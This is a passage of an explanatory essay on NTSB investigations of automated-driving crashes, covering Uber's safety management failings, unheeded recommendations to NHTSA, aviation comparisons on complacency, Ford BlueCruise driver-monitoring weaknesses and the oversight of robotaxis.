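- Safety policy assigns responsibilities and sets the methods for managing risk. Uber's test unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management. A proper policy would have given someone with relevant expertise clear responsibility for the risks of road testing.
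- Safety risk management identifies hazards and decides whether the existing controls are enough. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Its software was still poorly prepared for such people. An SMS would have required Uber to assess that gap, and to do so again before it switched off Volvo's braking or took the second person out of the car.
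- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work in practice. Uber had a rule against phones and cameras that could show whether operators obeyed it. It needed to review the videos regularly, not mainly after a complaint.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with moving dummies. But the phone rule was part of a larger booklet, and employees never individually signed it. Uber also encouraged them to report one another's violations, which must have become harder once they worked alone.

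The list helps explain why the remedy differed from the ones the Board had proposed for Tesla. In the Tesla cases, the Board could name a hazard and ask for a specific safeguard, such as better driver monitoring. An experimental system will also fail in ways nobody has identified yet, so the company needs a way to keep finding hazards and add protection before it understands all of them.

An SMS doesn't guarantee good decisions. Even with one, Uber could still have judged the risk of moving to one operator acceptable and gone ahead. Many of its most useful improvements came before it had a complete SMS. By the time it resumed road testing in December 2018, it had put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had removed the one-second delay, and its software now kept an object's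 history when the classification changed. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests that the incompatibility had been a solvable engineering problem.

### Asking regulators to check

The Board issued six recommendations, which Sumwalt sent out in letters dated 11 December 2019 (NTSB (2019) collects them). It asked Uber to complete its SMS (H-19-52). The two most ambitious requests went to NHTSA:

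- H-19-47 asked it to require a safety self-assessment report from anyone testing, or planning to test, a developmental automated driving system on public roads.
- H-19-48 asked it to evaluate those reports continually and decide whether the safeguards were appropriate, including the monitoring of operators.

NHTSA already had guidance covering 12 areas of safety and invited companies to submit self-assessments. But submission was voluntary, and NHTSA did not evaluate what it received. Sixteen companies had submitted self-assessments by the time of the Board's report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. At the hearing where Sumwalt testified on 20 November, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that some self-assessments read more like "a marketing brochure". James Owens, NHTSA's acting head, told the senators that the agency adopts standards when technologies are proven and the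 evidence is clear.

Owens's position is a reasonable argument against setting detailed performance standards too early, but a weaker one against H-19-47 and H-19-48, because a regulator can ask who monitors the operators without knowing how to evaluate the software. The Board acknowledged that there was no standard measure of how well a self-driving system perceives its surroundings, so NHTSA's evaluations would have depended heavily on judgment.

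Pennsylvania offers some evidence that such judgment can work. After the Tempe crash, the state began reviewing companies' plans for training operators and keeping them attentive. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before granting a permit. Reviewers therefore found gaps in the paperwork, but this doesn't show that their questions prevented crashes.

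Arizona required no application when a test car had a person inside, but companies testing empty cars had to submit a statement that they met some basic requirements. The Board asked Arizona to require a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention (H-19-49), and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit (H-19-50). It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same (H-19-51).

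By early 2021 only the association had fully satisfied the Board. In comments signed by Sumwalt on 1 February, the NTSB (2021) rated NHTSA's response to both of its recommendations unacceptable and was still waiting for a reply from Arizona. NHTSA was considering a safety framework for automated driving and had described companies as doing rigorous safety analysis before testing on public roads. The NTSB called this description "probably unrealistic". Besides the Tempe crash, it cited a 2017 shuttle crash in Las Vegas. The shuttle's operator had told NHTSA that an attendant could take control, but the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller.

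In its comments, the NTSB also argued that Tesla was testing highly automated technology on public roads, with little oversight, when it released a beta version of Full Self-Driving to customers. Tesla compares poorly with Uber here, since Uber's operators at least had weeks of training for the job.

NHTSA's next major step came in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a national programme to review companies that operate automated vehicles, but participation would be voluntary. Crash reports can reveal a dangerous test programme after a crash, but the Board wanted NHTSA to examine the programme beforehand.

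### The Aurora interview

Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles. Sumwalt spoke at the company in June 2021, shortly before he retired, and Aurora (2021) published an interview with him. By then the Board had closed its recommendation to Uber with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which Sumwalt said only five other highway recommendations had received since 2010. He explained that the unit had worked openly with regulators, set up a safety management system and promoted such systems to the rest of the industry.

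Aurora had an interest in publishing this praise, and the page ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs on its safety team. But the rating came from the Board, so it is more than publicity. It covers how the unit managed safety, not how well its cars drove. In 2019 Uber expected that putting the SMS fully in place would take until 2024, and Sumwalt did not explain in the interview how the unit satisfied the Board so much sooner.

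He also credited SMS with much of the airlines' safety record. After a large fatal accident in February 2009, he said, US airlines went nine years without a passenger death while carrying six billion people. With SMS, they could "truly anticipate their risks" and reduce them to an acceptable level.

The dates make this hard to establish. The FAA issued its rule requiring SMS at passenger airlines in January 2015 and gave them until March 2018 to comply. The nine years ended that April, when an engine failure killed a passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight. Airlines therefore had to comply fully for only about the last month of the period. Some had started earlier under a voluntary FAA programme, so SMS may well have contributed. But the government also introduced stricter rules on pilots' experience and rest during those years, and the overall record doesn't show what effect each change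 had.

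## How well does the comparison between cockpit and car hold?

Sumwalt's argument depends on a resemblance between supervising a partly automated car and supervising an autopilot, but drivers and pilots do these jobs under very different conditions. Jana Price of the NTSB set out the main differences in a talk in Oslo in May 2019, while Sumwalt was chairman:

| | Aviation | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Less variable | More variable |
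| Time to take over | Longer | Shorter |
| Training | Airline pilots have more than 1,500 hours, then proficiency checks every six months | Private drivers have 0 to 50 hours of practice, then no checks |
| Regulation | The FAA covers aircraft, airports, air traffic, pilot training and airlines | Several federal agencies, the states and cities share the work |
| Accidents | 1,335 | About 7.3 million |
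| Evidence after a crash | Flight recorders must capture set data | Few requirements and little standardisation |

Price concluded that advice about designing systems applies broadly, while advice about training works best where users are highly trained and closely regulated. The NTSB's recommendations fit this pattern. In 1984 a Scandinavian Airlines jet overran a runway after its autothrottle malfunctioned and the crew didn't notice. The NTSB recommended changes to procedures and training, including flying by hand when needed. After the Williston crash, it recommended design limits, better driver monitoring and better data, but made no recommendations aimed at drivers themselves.

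Data recording should transfer easily from aircraft to cars, because a recorder works the same way whoever is operating the vehicle, but cars are still far behind. Ford took two weeks to learn that one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash in San Antonio in February 2024, and it found out from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB found that the module meant to save camera images and automation data had recorded nothing about the crash. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to consider adding automation data to the US requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

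Airlines also share safety data with one another, which may be harder for carmakers to copy. Hart points out in *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown* that carmakers, unlike airlines, advertise themselves as the safest. A carmaker that shares what it has learned could lose an advantage, and sharing could raise antitrust questions.

### The same lapse in the air and on the road

On 13 February 2008, both pilots of go! Flight 1002 fell asleep about halfway through a 51-minute trip from Honolulu to Hilo with 40 passengers. They did not answer controllers' calls for about 18 minutes, while the autopilot held a constant heading at cruising altitude. The aircraft flew 26 miles past Hilo before the pilots woke, turned back and landed safely. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009) attributes the lapse to fatigue. The captain had undiagnosed sleep apnoea, and both pilots had worked several early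 starts in a row. The flight shows how long an aircraft can sometimes go without anybody watching, although the role of fatigue means it is not an example of complacency.

At 74 mph, the Williston car would have travelled about 66 metres during even a two-second glance at a phone. In 18 minutes it would have travelled about 36 kilometres, past junctions and through other traffic. An aircraft at cruising altitude usually has nothing in its path for many miles, and controllers keep other aircraft away from it, whereas Joshua Brown's path stayed clear only as long as every other driver gave way.

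The pilots were also lucky to be carrying fuel for the return flight. Without it, the aircraft could have flown only 22.5 minutes past Hilo before it risked running out of fuel on the way back. They were also lucky to have fallen asleep early enough to wake soon after passing Hilo. A lapse at cruising altitude can still kill people, but the crew may have tens of minutes to recover.

Pilots usually have more time to react than drivers do, but this advantage is much smaller near the ground. *Learning by Deadly Example* (Bigelow, 2021) reports that Eastern 401 crashed five seconds after the captain asked what was happening. Most of the monitoring errors in Sumwalt's 1997 study began outside steady cruise, so his evidence about pilots comes mainly from the parts of a flight that are most like driving.

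### Are drivers too unlike pilots?

"It's not comparable," Antonello De Galicia, a safety engineer at Jaguar Land Rover who had worked at Airbus, told Bigelow. Pilots train far more than drivers and may have considerable time to respond when the automation signals them to take over.

One can also argue the opposite from the same facts, because if trained crews miss failures, drivers with almost no training will probably miss them too. Bruce Landsberg, who had been Sumwalt's vice chairman, said, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time, and therein lies the problem." That explanation applies to drivers as well as pilots.

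*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) gives an example of professionals relying on a backup. In 1988 an airline crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The system meant to warn them of this mistake wasn't working that day, and 14 people died. This resembles the primary/backup inversion that Sumwalt warned about in 2012.

The second argument is convincing about the danger, but it doesn't show that the airlines' remedies will work for drivers. Casner, a NASA researcher, and Hutchins, of the University of California San Diego, believe that training will work. They accept that drivers are less carefully selected and trained than pilots, but don't think this is a reason to leave them untrained. Airlines first tried longer manuals, which grew from 342 pages for a 1970 Boeing 727 to about 1,500 for a 1983 Boeing 757. Later they taught pilots how the automation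 works, how their own attention drifts and how their job has changed.

As evidence that this worked, Casner and Hutchins note that the US airline crash rate stayed level from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. The rate reached its present low only after airlines had brought research on pilots and automation into their training. The timing suggests that the training helped, but a graph of crashes by year can't separate its effect from that of everything else airlines did.

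The evidence on drivers is more direct. Casner and Hutchins cite two studies in which even simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how drivers perceived and used automation. They also cite a survey in which 11 percent of drivers said they would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film with a highway driving system on. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* reports that Casner and Hutchins suggested reviving driver education in high schools. Most drivers still receive little if any training on these systems, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025).

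Training would probably help drivers who overestimate what their car can do more than those who know its limits and look away anyway. In its 2026 report on two Ford crashes, the NTSB said unfamiliarity with the system had played no part in either crash, or in the earlier partial-automation crashes it had investigated. That is hard to reconcile with its own finding that Brown's use of Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of the system's limits, but it helps explain why the Board still prioritizes design over instruction.

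### The 2026 review of hands-free driving

Both Ford crashes involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another hit a stationary car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of those two cars. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash.

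The Fords had much better monitoring than the Teslas in the Board's earlier cases. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes, and the car gave an alert when the driver looked away for five seconds without a break. The San Antonio car was travelling fast enough to cover 167 metres in that time. A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road for a total of one second. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

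In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the wheel. Investigators recreated her position with another driver and found that when he looked at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

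The drivers were also the only protection against this hazard. The Fords' automatic emergency braking was on, but the conditions were probably beyond its capabilities. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because it feared false alarms and sudden braking for road signs or bridges. The owner's manual warned of other limitations but didn't specifically mention this one. The Asiana crew had faced a similar problem with Boeing's autothrottle.

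The Board found that distraction and overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The Philadelphia crash is the weaker evidence for complacency, because alcohol had impaired the driver and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. According to Newsday, Ford responded that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention.

People died in these cases even though Ford had taken steps the Board had asked for under Sumwalt. It had restricted hands-free driving to suitable roads and installed a camera to monitor drivers, which the NTSB praised. Part of the reason is that drivers could satisfy the monitoring too easily. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, and another when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count.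 The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system meeting this standard would probably have warned him more.

It is less clear that he would have heeded it. BlueCruise alerted him 29 seconds before the crash and again with eight seconds left, when he was still about 270 metres from the Honda. He looked up long enough to clear the second alert, then went back to the screen. A warning that people can dismiss with a glance does little to keep them watching. The NTSB thinks designs that keep the driver involved are a stronger approach than warnings.

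The Board made six new recommendations, whose numbers appear in NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*:

- H-26-1 asks the Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds that fit what the systems can handle.
- H-26-2 and H-26-3 ask NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record what the automation was doing.
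- H-26-4 asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, can tell the road from a phone held in front of it, and gives alerts soon enough to limit time spent looking away.
- H-26-5 asks Ford to make the same improvements to monitoring in its new vehicles.
- H-26-6 asks Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise use and to limit speeding.

The Board closed its 2020 requests to NHTSA on driver monitoring and replaced them with H-26-4. Its 2017 request for a way to verify design limits, H-17-38, was still on the list of open priorities in April 2026.

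### Attention on ordinary trips

Crash investigations can't show how most people behave, because they start with cases where something went wrong. Studies of everyday driving are more useful for that, and the NTSB cites several, though it doesn't give their sample sizes. In these studies, drivers were more likely to do other things with partial automation on than when driving manually, and they looked away from the road for longer.

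Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded how people drove with systems that required hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 70 mph. The warnings are good evidence that drivers ignored the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel, but not that they had stopped watching the road.

Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared generations of one manufacturer's system and found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with the later version, which could steer for longer without interruption. This fits the 1993 laboratory result on consistent automation. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when the car shared the steering with them and was less precise about staying in the centre of the lane. Drivers can feel that such a system is imperfect, which discourages them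 from relying on it. This approach can't help when their hands are off the wheel.

Homendy described a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers gradually learned the sequence of driver-monitoring alerts and did other things between them. If that is typical, monitoring needs some consequence that drivers can't easily learn to avoid, such as losing access to the automation.

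None of this establishes how much danger the inattention creates, and the evidence that people watch less is considerably stronger than the evidence that they crash more as a result. People may switch the automation on when the road is easy, or because they already want to use their phone, so comparisons with manual driving can exaggerate the automation's effect. Homendy also cited an IIHS finding that partial automation had not lowered crash rates, but she did not say that it had raised them.

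### When nobody sits at the wheel

Christopher Hart, whose statement on the Williston crash Sumwalt had joined, later argued that driverless cars go beyond aviation's precedents. In *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (Hart, 2021), he wrote that aviation's biggest problems with automation came from how people and machines worked together, so that history is of limited use when the vehicle has no operator. But driverless cars still face the problem behind his earlier call for a "graceful exit" when automation can't handle a situation.

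Hart returned to the 2009 bird strike in New York, after which the crew landed on the Hudson River. Just before touching the water, the pilots tried to raise the nose to soften the impact. A feature designed to damp an unwanted flight motion stopped them from raising it as far as they wanted. Its designers had probably not considered a landing on water. The crew still landed safely, but passengers in a car without controls can't intervene, so Hart concluded that the car itself must "fail safe".

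Hart disclosed that he had worked as a consultant helping Uber resume its road tests. In his earlier article, he anticipated two more differences between self-driving cars and aircraft. Some car software would learn from experience, whereas most aviation automation responds the same way every time until its designers change it. Simulators can replace much of the real-world testing of aircraft automation, but roads vary too much for that, so companies have to test cars on public streets with human monitors. Those monitors can become complacent, as happened in Tempe.

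Complacency may also persist among the remote staff of robotaxi services, depending on their job. Someone who watches several cars for mistakes that the cars haven't noticed has a task much like a pilot's, but with less feeling for what the vehicle is doing. Someone who only answers a car's requests for help doesn't need constant vigilance, but may approve what the car proposes too readily. The nearest evidence is a 2001 study Homendy described, in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they passively monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it, especially when traffic was heavy. Applying this to robotaxi staff is an inference, because controllers do a different job.

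Other human errors remain even without an operator. Hart mentions an automated airport train in Miami that hit a wall in 2008 because of a maintenance mistake. Companies can also be too confident that they have fixed a problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 2,900 of Waymo's robotaxis are under federal scrutiny. The company had changed its software to stop them from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of it continued. In 2020, under Sumwalt, the Board asked NHTSA to check how well developers' safety plans covered school buses (H-20-10). The Board still rated NHTSA's response unacceptable in April 2026.

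Perez (2026) reports in *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* that Waymo's safety record is improving, with some caveats. For driverless cars, aviation is probably more useful as a comparison for oversight than for attention. Conner (2026) argues in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that airlines have almost no passenger deaths because of what leaders decide is "safe enough", not because driving is inherently riskier. Conner goes too far in dismissing inherent risk, since roads are much more varied, but regulators can demand aviation's level of scrutiny without assuming that the two environments are alike.

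### Sumwalt after the Board

Sumwalt appears to have said little publicly about automated cars since he retired from the Board in 2021. He didn't mention them in *It Takes a Village*, a long 2025 podcast interview from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. He said there should be "social outrage" over road deaths, especially those due to impaired driving. When the host asked what safety management systems could offer other kinds of transport, including highways, he explained the general method without applying it to vehicle automation.

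Sumwalt explained that the NTSB doesn't have to consider cost or feasibility, so some of its recommendations are "stretch goals", while regulators must weigh costs against benefits. His example was Positive Train Control, which the Board sought in a similar form in 1990, a couple of decades before the technology was ready. His explanation is relevant to the Board's long dispute with NHTSA, although he wasn't talking about that agency, and it is more sympathetic to a regulator's position than what he told the Senate in 2019. Driver monitoring is also much further along than train control was in 1990. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that track a driver's gaze and warn of distraction.
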